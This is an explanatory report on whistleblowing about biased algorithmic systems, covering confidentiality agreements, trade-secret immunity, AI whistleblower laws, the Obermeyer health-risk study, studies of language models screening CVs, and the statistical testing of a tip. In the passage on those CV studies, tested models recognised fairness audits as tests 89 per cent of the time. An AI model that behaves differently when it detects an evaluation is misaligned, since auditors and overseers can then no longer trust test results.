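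The law professor Hannah Bloch-Wehba takes a broader view of disclosure and its effects, and includes leaks by volunteers as well as employees. In *The Promise and Perils of Tech Whistleblowing*, Bloch-Wehba (2024) finds "radical information asymmetries" throughout technology law. She writes that whistleblowers and leakers have prompted congressional hearings, new bills and critical press coverage, yet scholars who called for transparency had largely overlooked them. *Can Whistleblowing Save Tech?* (Bloch-Wehba, 2023) opens with her best-known example, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who gave tens of thousands of pages of internal documents to the SEC, Congress and the Wall Street Journal.

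Facebook built and ran its product and had studied the effects, so one person could copy documents about all three. Few employees of a hiring-software vendor could do the same. Bloch-Wehba's account is also hard to combine with Katyal's, because hearings and press coverage follow from publicity, whereas Katyal's legal route depends on confidentiality and gives no immunity to someone who goes to a journalist. A leak that changed the law but led to no sanction would earn no reward.

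But publicity may be the only thing that works against harmful software that breaks no law. An agency can do little about the tool that reads two-column CVs as blank pages, while a newspaper could embarrass the vendor into fixing it within a week.

### Confidentiality agreements

Technology companies often require staff to sign nondisclosure agreements, which forbid them to share confidential information. Many also use nondisparagement agreements, which forbid criticism. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign both or lose shares they had already earned. The terms would have indefinitely barred former staff from criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts.

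OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. According to AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, the company then removed the nondisparagement clauses and released most former employees from them. Anthropic dropped similar clauses from its standard agreements. But these were the two companies' own decisions. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that American law strongly favours freedom of contract, so by default an employer can still ask staff to sign such terms.

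A court may refuse on public policy grounds to enforce an agreement against a genuine whistleblower. But the engineer who knows about the rule on gaps can't be sure of that in advance, and her employer can afford to litigate for longer than she can. A broad agreement may therefore keep her quiet even if a court would eventually refuse to enforce it.

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the agency about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The agency can act against a company for the wording of its contracts, without waiting for the company to sue a whistleblower. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers relied on this rule when they complained to the SEC about the company's agreements.

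Rule 21F-17 protects only communications about securities law. The engineer's nondisclosure agreement can't lawfully stop her from sending the SEC a test report that contradicts what the vendor told investors. If she sends the same report to the EEOC as evidence of discrimination, the rule doesn't protect her, and she would have to rely on other protections and on a court's view of public policy.

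### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that has economic value because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A hiring tool's source code will often qualify. Someone who wrongfully discloses it can face a lawsuit and even criminal charges, whatever her contract says.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 exempts people from liability under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". They may also include the secret in a court document filed under seal. Companies are supposed to mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements, so employees should have a chance to learn about it.

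Katyal considers the provision promising because it refers to any violation of law. It therefore covers discrimination, whereas much whistleblower law covers only a particular field, such as securities or food safety. Because the violation need only be "suspected", the engineer doesn't have to know how the case would end. The immunity also covers evidence of an unjustified disparate impact, so she may lawfully give it to the EEOC, even though the agency has chosen not to pursue such cases.

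The immunity doesn't cover disclosures about lawful harm. An engineer who knows that a tool reads two-column CVs as blank pages may not suspect a violation, in which case she has no special right to reveal how it works to anyone. The immunity also doesn't cover disclosures to journalists, academics or campaign groups. Because it applies only to trade-secret law, it is no defence to a charge of computer hacking. Katyal would like Congress to add a matching exception to the hacking law.

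How much an insider takes also matters. In *JDS Uniphase v. Jennings* (2007), a former employee who had kept many confidential documents argued that the policy behind the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an earlier law on corporate fraud, justified keeping them. The judge replied that the act did not authorise "disgruntled employees to pilfer a wheelbarrow" full of company papers. The decision predates the 2016 immunity, but an insider would still be wise to take only what shows the suspected violation.

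The immunity may partly overcome the problem of divided knowledge. The engineer can't safely explain the rule about gaps to the recruiter, who is neither an official nor a lawyer. But each of them can go to the same lawyer, who could compare the rule with the interview list and see whether there is a case. The SEC already lets groups of whistleblowers share an award. However, the engineer and the recruiter would have to find the same lawyer without knowing about each other, which might happen if a few firms became known for this kind of work.

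### Code, model weights and personal data

In the United States, an insider probably has immunity for handing over source code if she had permission to see it, gives it in confidence to an official or a lawyer, and does so only to report a suspected violation. Katyal thinks employees should feel free to do this. The immunity doesn't excuse breaking into files she had no right to open. An engineer who copies the company's entire codebase when the rule about gaps takes up forty lines will also find it harder to show that reporting was her only purpose.

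Model weights are the numbers that a machine-learning system derives from its training data and uses to calculate its results. Legally they are much like source code, since a company can protect both as trade secrets. They are usually a poor choice of evidence, because a competitor may be able to use them to copy the whole product, which gives the company an obvious reason to call the disclosure theft. An official who opens the file will also see millions of numbers, with no labels to show which ones affect how the tool treats career breaks. A list of the features the tool uses, or the results of a test with the career-break rule removed, would be much easier to understand and much less valuable to a rival.

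LawAI argues against protecting every disclosure because a company could then, for example, hire a competitor's engineer and get the competitor's model weights from her. This is a fair reason to limit who may receive secret material, but not to stop officials from receiving it.

The recruiter's files also contain other people's names, addresses and career histories. Immunity under trade-secret law doesn't give an insider permission under privacy law to copy or disclose this data. An applicant who suffered discrimination might be glad that somebody copied her CV, but the other 1,999 applicants didn't agree to have theirs copied.

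The recruiter can usually avoid copying the files. She can report the totals and dates, describe where the employer stores the applications, and let the agency demand the files. In California the employer must keep the data for four years, so it should still exist when the agency asks. If she thinks someone is about to delete it, she should probably tell a lawyer before she copies anything.

European law goes further in protecting people who take documents. Under the EU whistleblower directive, a person who reports a covered breach is not liable for how she obtained the information, unless obtaining it was a crime in itself. She also does not breach a confidentiality agreement if she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary. Katyal notes that the EU's rules on trade secrets also contain an exception for revealing misconduct to protect the general public interest.

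### Which whistleblower laws cover a biased hiring tool?

A right to disclose information doesn't by itself stop an employer from firing the person who discloses it. That requires anti-retaliation protection, and legislators have written the newest AI laws and bills mostly to address other harms.

| Law or bill | Whom it protects | What they may report | Does it cover the hiring tool? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
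| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees in California | Suspected violations of any federal, state or local law | Yes, if the employee reasonably believes the tool discriminates unlawfully | None |
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier AI developers who work on serious risks | Dangers from catastrophic risks, and violations of the act | No | None |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Employees and contractors, current and former | Violations of federal law involving AI, certain serious dangers and security lapses | Yes, as a suspected violation of Title VII | None |
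| EU whistleblower directive with the AI Act | Workers, contractors, job applicants and others | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, and of the AI Act | Partly now, and more fully from December 2027 | Not required |

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code is the oldest of the American measures and the most useful here. It protects an employee who reports a suspected violation to a government agency or to someone with authority inside the company. LawAI calls it the most important existing protection for staff at frontier AI companies, which develop the most advanced models. It has no definition of AI that might exclude a biased tool. An engineer at a Californian vendor would need reasonable cause to believe that the tool violates discrimination law. A test report showing a ratio of 0.6 would probably give her that, but her case would be weaker if she had only the rule about gaps.

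Section 1102.5 also protects reports that people make as part of their jobs. Ganz and Koch warn that many states don't consistently protect such reports, so an employer can argue that a safety researcher who raised a concern was only doing her job. That gap would hurt the people most likely to discover bias, such as the vendor's tester, whose job is to find disparities.

California's newer law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), does not help her. Its whistleblower provisions cover employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and a hiring vendor is unlikely to be a frontier developer. The danger they report must also arise from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines partly by how the harm comes about, such as through a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.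 SB 53 also protects reports that a developer has broken the act's rules, including its ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. Such a statement resembles the false logbook in the ship cases, but it does not concern the kind of harm she would report.

The federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, is better than its supporters' emphasis on safety suggests. Its definition of an "AI violation" includes any violation of federal law, such as a breach of Title VII, that is related to the development, deployment or use of AI or committed in the course of it. The definition also includes a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. An insider needs only a reasonable belief that a violation occurred, which suits people who each know only part of what happened.

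Under the bill, a worker could report to a regulator, the Attorney General, Congress or a manager with power to act. If her employer punished her, she could seek her job back and twice her lost pay. No contract could waive these rights. The bill doesn't require the violator to be the worker's employer, so it would protect the vendor's engineer from her own employer even if the customer committed the violation. This would improve on Title VII, which already forbids employers to punish workers for opposing discrimination. Title VII helps the recruiter, but the engineer's position is less clear when the people harmed had applied to a firm other than her employer.

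The bill has gaps, however. It excludes any "common commercial product" that has AI embedded in it, such as a word processor, and a vendor could argue that this describes a scoring feature inside widely used personnel software. The bill might also miss iTutorGroup's age rule, the clearest example of unlawful screening, even though it covers subtler ones. Software that simply rejects anyone over a certain age doesn't learn, so it may not count as AI.

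The bill also doesn't cover violations of state law. If the tool used ZIP codes as a proxy for race in breach of Illinois law, an engineer who reported only that breach would have no protection. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, therefore recommend extending the bill to state laws on AI. They also point out that the bill stops a company from using a confidentiality agreement against someone who makes a protected report but doesn't forbid the company from discouraging reports in the first place. They want a ban modelled on the SEC's rule.

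Gitau and colleagues' most important proposal for divided knowledge is to cover anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They would also protect anyone who helps someone else report, which the engineer and the recruiter would need if they met. The bill, by contrast, defines an employer as whoever pays the person for work, so an outside evaluator who tests a company's model has no protection against that company. New York's bias auditors would be in the same position. An auditor's employee who reported a false audit would be protected from her own firm, but not from the client whose figures she had questioned.

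Such definitions have determined who was protected under earlier laws. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects people who report fraud at listed companies. According to Gitau and colleagues, the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under it, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary. Congress extended the protection to subsidiaries in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that it also covered employees of contractors. Another federal law already protects the staff of government contractors and subcontractors, so an engineer whose company sells hiring software to a federal agency may be better protected than one whose company sells it only to private firms.

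Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects someone who goes to the press, and specialists disagree about whether they should. Gitau and colleagues recommend protecting public disclosure when other routes have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. In a paper from the same month, Ganz and Koch, who also co-wrote the Gitau paper, advise against such protection because it would be unprecedented in the United States.

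The EU directive protects public disclosure in some circumstances and covers a wide range of people, including contractors, shareholders, trainees and job applicants. It applies only to breaches of EU law in listed fields, which include data protection and product safety but not equal treatment at work. An insider could use it to report that an employer let software reject people without the safeguards that data-protection law requires. The directive doesn't guarantee protection for a report that is only about bias against women, though some countries have extended their own laws to cover discrimination.

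The AI Act fills part of this gap. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that the Act's whistleblower provisions build on the directive and that the Act creates a right to complain to market surveillance authorities. Once the duties for hiring tools begin in December 2027, an engineer could report that the developer never examined its training data for bias.

None of these measures pays insiders for reporting. Gitau and colleagues want to fine companies that retaliate, up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue for each violation, but they don't propose giving insiders a share of penalties for the underlying misconduct. Congress has considered rewards for reporting one AI-related offence, breaching the export controls that restrict sales of advanced chips. Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* describes bills from 2025 that would copy the SEC programme for these breaches.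 Chip smuggling is more like accounting fraud than like algorithmic bias, because smugglers generally know what they are shipping.

A whistleblower also needs to know more to earn a reward than to qualify for protection. Under section 1102.5 or the federal bill, the recruiter could keep her job because she reasonably believed that her figures showed discrimination, even if an investigation later cleared the employer. To earn a reward, she would need a successful case, which would require the engineer's explanation and the sales manager's records, and she may have no way of getting either.

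## How skewed training data causes harm without an obvious culprit

Even if the engineer and the recruiter worked out together how the hiring tool turns women away, they might be unable to name anyone who had done wrong. The vendor's engineers collected real applications and trained the software on them in the usual way, and nobody told them to make it favor men.

### Four ways data can make a system discriminate

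The data may contain too few examples of some group. Suppose a vendor trains a tool on 10,000 applications, of which only 200 come from people who studied abroad. The tool misjudges 30 per cent of those 200 and 5 per cent of the other 9,800, which makes 60 and 490 mistakes, or 550 in all. A manager who checks only the overall figure sees a tool that is right more than 94 per cent of the time. Training usually aims to reduce total errors, and getting the 200 right reduces that total only a little. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* gives a medical example, the Framingham score for heart disease, which worked well for white people of European descent but overestimated the risk for some others.

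More applications from people who studied abroad would probably help that tool, but more data would not help where past decisions were biased. If recruiters preferred men, training the software on another 10,000 of their decisions would only make it reproduce that preference more precisely. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) points out a similar problem with policing software. The software predicts recorded crime, and police record more crime among the people they watch most closely.

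A label can also measure the wrong thing, even if every record is accurate and was made without prejudice. A hospital that wants to find its sickest patients may train software on medical bills, because it has bills for everyone. But a patient who can't take time off work to see a doctor may have small bills however ill he is.

Finally, an input can stand in for a protected trait, as gaps in employment partly do for sex in the hiring tool.

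### Why deleting the protected trait doesn't cure them

Deleting race or sex from the data, the obvious remedy, adds no examples of the missing group and corrects no labels, and the other inputs may still reveal the trait. An experiment in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) added one line to anonymous CVs, naming an alumni network at either a historically Black college or a mostly white one. That line biased how language models, the technology behind chatbots, treated the candidates, though the paper acknowledges that a college also signals prestige and region.

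Deleting sex from the data can even cause an error. Suppose that among borrowers with identical financial records, 8 per cent of women and 12 per cent of men fail to repay. If there are equal numbers of each, a model that cannot use sex will predict 10 per cent for everyone, and the women will pay too much interest.

In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) examined 79,251 personal loans from 2019 at an American online lender whose pricing model excluded race and sex. If the lender had priced risk accurately, loans to each group should have been about equally profitable, but it earned 9.1 per cent on loans to women and 8.3 per cent on loans to men. It earned 7.7 per cent on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3 and 8.8 per cent on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. The lender withheld its own risk score, so the researchers built a substitute from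 the same inputs. The substitute overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers.

Adding race and sex to the model fixed the error, but fair-lending law forbids lenders from using them. Coots and colleagues stress that such an error doesn't necessarily mean anyone was negligent. An insider who reported this lender would be reporting people who left out race and sex because the law required it.

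### A health-risk score that predicted cost

The best-known case of a label that measured the wrong thing comes from American health care. Obermeyer and colleagues studied the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for a programme that offered extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. The hospital automatically put forward patients with risk scores in the top 3 per cent and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45 per cent.

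The algorithm used each patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict the total cost of their care in the next. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year. The researchers suggest that poverty, distrust and doctors' prejudices kept Black patients from getting care they needed.

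If a hospital will spend $12,000 next year on a white patient and $10,200 on an equally ill Black patient, an algorithm that predicts both sums perfectly will still rank the white patient higher. With a cut-off of $11,000, only the white patient gets the extra nurse. In the real data, Black patients at the cut-off for automatic selection had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

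The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data, again without race, varying only the label each model learned to predict. They compared the patients each model placed in its top 3 per cent.

| What the model learned to predict | Black share of the top group | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
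| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost would raise the number of Black patients in a top group of 1,000 from 141 to 267. But the group would include fewer of the hospital's most expensive patients, which matters if the programme is meant to save money.

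The paper also reports a larger rise, from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, in a simulation that replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black ones until patients at the cut-off were equally ill. None of the retrained models came close to 46.5 per cent.

Doctors had the final say on who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if doctors had chosen at random among people with similar scores.

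The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The company then worked with the researchers and tried training the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The company and the researchers hoped to include the improvement in a later version, but it is unclear whether hospitals received it.

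Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* reports that Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that sold the algorithm, publicly called the study's conclusions "misleading", arguing that health systems use much information besides cost to select patients. The enrolment figures suggest that, at this hospital at least, the other information made little difference. In October 2019, two New York regulators told UnitedHealth to prove that the algorithm was not racially biased or stop using it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*.

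The study also prompted work elsewhere. Milliman, another company that sells risk scores, began checking its own models for the same bias. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method that can identify the less biased label from the records of only 1,024 patients. But the underlying problem remains. In *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms*, Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025) want to change the formulas that set payments to private Medicare plans so that the formulas don't reinforce existing gaps in spending.

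### Language models that screen job applicants

Employers increasingly use language models to read CVs. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 of these models on CVs without names. For each of 100 real job advertisements in Singapore, they generated one neutral CV and 40 variants with the same qualifications. The variants differed only in the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies listed, which the researchers chose to suggest a man or a woman of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian background.

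The tested models could infer ethnicity and sex almost perfectly from CV details such as languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. One model could infer ethnicity from languages alone, but could infer sex only when activities, volunteering and hobbies were combined. When the models compared each variant with the neutral CV, the win rates of the most and least successful groups differed by about 6.5 percentage points on average across models. CVs that suggested Chinese men usually ranked first, and those that suggested Malay or Indian women tended to rank near the bottom. Asking the models to explain their decisions did not reliably help.

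Two other studies kept the names and varied them. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidates who were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose candidates with white-sounding names for a phone interview 2.12 percentage points more often. Every later model either showed no clear gap or favoured candidates with Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests.

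Developers may have trained their models to ignore names but not subtler clues. That would reconcile the three studies, but none of them tests it directly. Tan and colleagues filled their CVs with deliberately stereotyped details, so their results measure how vulnerable the models are, not how often real applicants lose out. Vohra and Ravikiran warn against treating their result as proof that the models are fair. When they asked models what an obvious comparison was for, the models identified it as a fairness or bias test 89 per cent of the time. The order of the candidates also affected the rankings at least as much as race appeared to.

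These models make the insider's position harder. A vendor that builds its hiring tool on another company's language model didn't choose the training data and probably can't see it. The bias may also change with a routine upgrade. In tests by Gao and colleagues, OpenAI's models favoured white-sounding names in 2023, slightly favoured Black-sounding ones in 2024, and showed no clear gap in 2026. An engineer relying on a 2023 test report might be reporting a bias that no longer existed.

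### No one who feels complicit

Perhaps nobody who built or used the health-risk algorithm knew it was biased. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests how each group of staff could have missed the flaw. The data scientists may not have realised how strongly unequal access to care affects cost, and the compliance staff may not have known how to check for it. The clinicians may not have known that a low score could reflect years of too little treatment.

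Clinicians are also badly placed to notice the harm, because they see one patient at a time. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes software for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before anyone independently evaluated it and found that it missed two thirds of cases.

Even an employee who checked the system for problems might have found none. According to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, a conventional check would have approved cost as a reliable, well-measured label. A reward can't prompt someone to report a system they have checked and believe works.

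### What an insider could still report

An innocent mistake can become misconduct once somebody notices it. Suppose the hiring vendor's tester finds the selection-rate ratio of 0.6 in March and traces it to the rule about gaps. In April her manager cuts the result from the report customers will see. In May an engineer asks to remove the rule, and the sales director refuses because it would delay a launch. In June the vendor tells a customer that its training data came from the careers of successful salespeople, though it has no sales figures.

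The company has now left a known gap unfixed, suppressed a test result, overruled a warning and described its data falsely. An insider could report any of these acts without proving how the bias first arose. Each act involves a particular person and date, and probably an email.

Of these, the false description is the most promising for someone who wants a reward, if the vendor made it to investors or a government buyer. The unfixed gap may be worse for applicants, but if the customer is a private company, there may be no reward to claim. An overruled warning could also have an innocent explanation, so the insider needs to know why her manager said no. The only available fix might have made the tool much less accurate or, as in the lending case, required the company to use race or sex unlawfully.

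### How documentation turns a worry into evidence

An engineer who tells an agency that "the data seemed skewed" gives it little to investigate. The dataset's documentation, sometimes called a datasheet, can make the complaint much more precise because it records where the data came from, how many people from each group it covers, what the label means and what the developer knows to be missing.

For the hiring tool, a datasheet might record that the label means "a recruiter offered this person the job" and that the vendor had no sales figures. If the vendor's brochure describes the data as the careers of successful salespeople, an official can compare the two documents without relying on the engineer's word. The date on the datasheet would also help show when the vendor knew what the data contained.

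A good form includes awkward questions, such as the one in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) about whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. If an employee answered "no" and the company sold the product anyway, it would struggle to claim ignorance. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) goes further and argues that the training data, the algorithm and the goal set for it should be available for examination. The data could then prove that a disparate impact exists and show how large it is.

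But documentation would not necessarily have exposed the flaw in the health-risk algorithm. An honest datasheet would have listed total medical cost as the label, and few people in the industry would have objected. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated this algorithm and the nine others most widely used for the same purpose by how well they predicted cost. *AI-driven high-risk pregnancy prediction* cites guidance that developers should also report performance for each subgroup, but such a report would have shown that the algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. To catch the flaw, the datasheet would have to require someone to consider whether cost is a fair measure of need.

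### Why companies may prefer not to test

A company that finds a bias creates a record that somebody could use against it. In interviews for *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), people who work on algorithmic fairness reported that their organisations feared liability if they discovered discrimination and had no clear plan to fix it. One said that "there's always this sort of balancing test that the lawyers are applying", in which they weigh the benefits of testing against the risk that the results leak or end up in a lawsuit. Others thought it was often easier not to collect the data.

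According to *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), most legal and policy teams tell their companies not to collect sensitive demographic data unless the law requires it. *Awareness in Practice* (2019) predicts that banks and employers will be especially reluctant to collect it, because they can already be liable for discriminatory outcomes. Federal guidelines may also discourage employers from collecting this data. As *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) explains, the guidelines require an employer to show that a selection method is valid only if the method has a disparate impact. An employer that doesn't track the demographics of the people it selects may never learn that it has to validate its method.

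A reward programme could make this worse, because it makes bad results more likely to leak. But liability can also encourage testing. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* points out that employers are legally responsible for whom they hire, so they want tools that will not get them sued, and vendors have a reason to build tools they can show to be unbiased. That pressure was probably stronger in 2019, before federal agencies stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases.

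*Awareness in Practice* raises the idea of a "safe harbour" that would shield companies from some liability when they study their own systems. If combined with whistleblower rewards, it would need a time limit. A company that tested its tool and found the ratio of 0.6 could keep its protection by fixing the rule within, say, six months, but would lose it if it did nothing. An insider could then earn a reward for reporting the delay, and the company would have less to fear from running the test. Legislators would also have to require some testing, because otherwise companies would still be safest if they didn't test at all.

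### Is knowing inaction common?

Not every biased system is an accident. Researchers had known for at least two decades before the 2019 study that American hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones. The maker of the health-risk algorithm may never have connected that finding with its choice to use cost as the label, but the information was available. A company that still sells a cost prediction as a measure of need is doing so seven years after the study documented the problem.

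The interviews from 2020 also suggest that some of the ignorance is deliberate. Lawyers who weigh whether to test for bias have at least considered that they might find some. Choosing not to test is often lawful, but it becomes reportable when the law requires a test or the company has promised one. A vendor that decides not to test and then assures a federal agency that its tool is fair may also be acting with reckless disregard under the False Claims Act.

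How common this is remains uncertain. The interviewees described a reluctance to look, and none of these studies documents a company that found a bias and buried the result. But outside researchers would have trouble finding buried results, and a reward might lead employees to report some of them. Employees can strengthen a future case by putting their concerns in writing. The vendor could say it had made an honest mistake until the tester's email in March, but after that it would have to explain why it did nothing.

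## How a tip about a biased system is tested and proved

The Coast Guard could check Salvador Lopez's tip by looking for a pipe. If an engineer sends an agency the tester's March email reporting that the hiring tool selected fewer women, the agency has to establish that the gap was real, that the tool caused it, and that the employer had no adequate justification.

### Sorting the tip and demanding records

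An official can do little with a tip that software is sexist unless it includes details to check. With the tool's name and version, the relevant dates, and the selection rates for men and women, the official knows which records to demand.

Insiders can save an agency a lot of time by helping it decide what to request. The SEC reports that in one investigation, a whistleblower helped staff prepare subpoenas and narrow their requests for documents. An agency that demands everything about an algorithm might receive a million pages, but an engineer may know that the selection figures are in a single spreadsheet.

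For the hiring tool, the agency would want the log of applications, with each person's score, the date, the software version and the result. It would also want a working copy of that version, the vendor's test reports, and later sales figures for the people hired.

Federal rules generally require private employers to keep job applications for only one year, or longer once somebody files a discrimination charge. An agency that wants several years of data may find that the employer has lawfully deleted most of it, except in states that require longer retention, such as California, where the minimum is four years.

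The employer may never have had the log, because many vendors run the software on their own computers and send customers only a ranked list. The agency then has to make a second demand, this time to the vendor, which may be in another country and may object that the log contains trade secrets or other customers' data. An insider who tells the agency where the log is can prevent months of delay.

The tool may also change after the tip. The vendor might retrain it in June for ordinary reasons, and by September nobody could run the version that rejected women in March. The agency should therefore order the vendor to preserve the old version before asking any other questions. Even that may fail if the tool relies on a language model that another company has withdrawn. The agency could still see from the log whom the tool rejected, but it could not rerun the tool to find out why.

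### Rerunning the tool

If the old version still exists, the agency's engineers can run the same applications through it and compare the new scores with those in the log. If the scores differ, the vendor may have supplied the wrong version, or a recruiter may have applied a filter afterwards. Language models can also score the same CV differently from one run to the next, so the engineers may need to score each CV several times.

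They can then test the effect of a single rule by switching it off. Suppose another of the vendor's customers receives 500 applications a month, 400 from men and 100 from women, and the tool selects 120 of the men and 21 of the women. The engineers switch off the rule about gaps in employment and again select the 141 applicants with the highest scores. The new list has 114 men and 27 women. The selection rate falls from 30 to 28.5 per cent for men and rises from 21 to 27 per cent for women, so the rule accounts for most of the difference between the two rates.

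This is much stronger evidence than the original list, because the applicants are the same people both times. It also links the disparity to a particular practice, as Title VII requires, and gives the agency a possible less discriminatory alternative. It doesn't show whether the alternative predicts sales equally well.

### Could the gap be chance?

At this employer the selection-rate ratio is 21 divided by 30, or 0.70. Under the four-fifths guideline, American officials generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. The guideline is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978, according to the law firm NT Lakis.

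A ratio of 0.70 is clearly below the threshold, but it would have been 0.80 if the tool had selected just three more women that month.

A two-proportion test measures how easily chance could produce the gap. It starts by assuming that men and women have the same underlying chance of selection. The best estimate of that chance is the overall rate, 141 out of 500, or 28.2 per cent. The next step is to work out how much the gap between the two rates would typically vary by luck:

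√(0.282 × 0.718 × (1/400 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.050

Dividing the observed gap of 0.09 by the typical variation of 0.050 gives a z of about 1.79, using unrounded figures. If the tool treated both sexes alike, a gap at least this large in either direction would turn up about 7 per cent of the time, which is a p-value of 0.07. Statisticians conventionally want a p-value below 0.05, which means a z of at least 1.96, so the result narrowly misses that threshold.

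With more applicants and the same selection rates, the gap stays the same but luck explains it less and less well.

| Records | Applicants | Ratio | z | p | Plausible range for the gap (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 500 | 0.70 | 1.79 | 0.07 | −0.2 to 18.2 points |
| Two months | 1,000 | 0.70 | 2.53 | 0.01 | 2.5 to 15.5 points |
| Ten months | 5,000 | 0.70 | 5.66 | Below 0.0000001 | 6.1 to 11.9 points |

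An insider with one month of logs therefore can't rule out chance by the usual standard, even if the tool is biased. An agency shouldn't reject her tip for that reason, because it can demand the logs for the other nine months, while she can't safely copy thousands more people's applications. A p-value of 0.07 also doesn't mean that the tool has a 7 per cent chance of being fair, or that the test has shown it to be fair.

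The agency still has to check that she didn't pick the worst month. Even with an unbiased tool, a recruiter who looked through a year of monthly lists would have about a one in three chance of finding at least one this bad for women.

Very large samples create the opposite problem. If a tool selects 30 per cent of 20,000 men and 28 per cent of 20,000 women, z is about 4.4, so the gap is almost certainly not luck. But the ratio of the two rates is 0.93, and an agency with limited staff might reasonably set the case aside. An agency needs both the ratio, which measures how large a disparity is, and the test, which measures how sure anyone can be that it isn't chance.

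The guideline may not last. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the Uniform Guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The opinion lacks the force of law, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), but the federal personnel office cited it when it removed the guidelines from its own rules in July. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines in November, effective January 2027.

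Rescinding the guidelines wouldn't change the statute or the statistical calculations, and courts accepted statistical tests before the guidelines existed. Employers would also lose an officially approved way to prove that a selection method is related to the job.

### When nobody recorded the applicants' sex

To calculate either figure, the agency has to know which applicants are women. Many employers ask only on a voluntary form, and some don't ask at all. The EEOC has also planned to end the guidelines' requirement that employers keep records that allow comparisons by race, sex and ethnicity.

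In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to abolish a set of reports on the make-up of employers' workforces. The best known, the EEO-1, covers private employers with at least 100 staff and costs employers about $273 million a year, by the agency's estimate as reported in the National Law Review. These reports count employees, not applicants, so they couldn't prove that the hiring tool was biased. But an official who had time to investigate only five of fifty tips could use the reports to see which companies employed unusually few saleswomen.

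Where the data is missing, investigators can infer sex from first names, or race from surnames and neighbourhoods, but even fairly good guesses can hide a disparity. The ten months of applications came from 4,000 men and 1,000 women. If the guess were wrong for one in ten of each, the group labelled "women" would contain 900 women and 400 men, and its selection rate would rise from 21 to 23.8 per cent. The rate for those labelled "men" would slip to 29.8 per cent. These errors alone would move the ratio from 0.70 to almost exactly 0.80, with no change to the tool.

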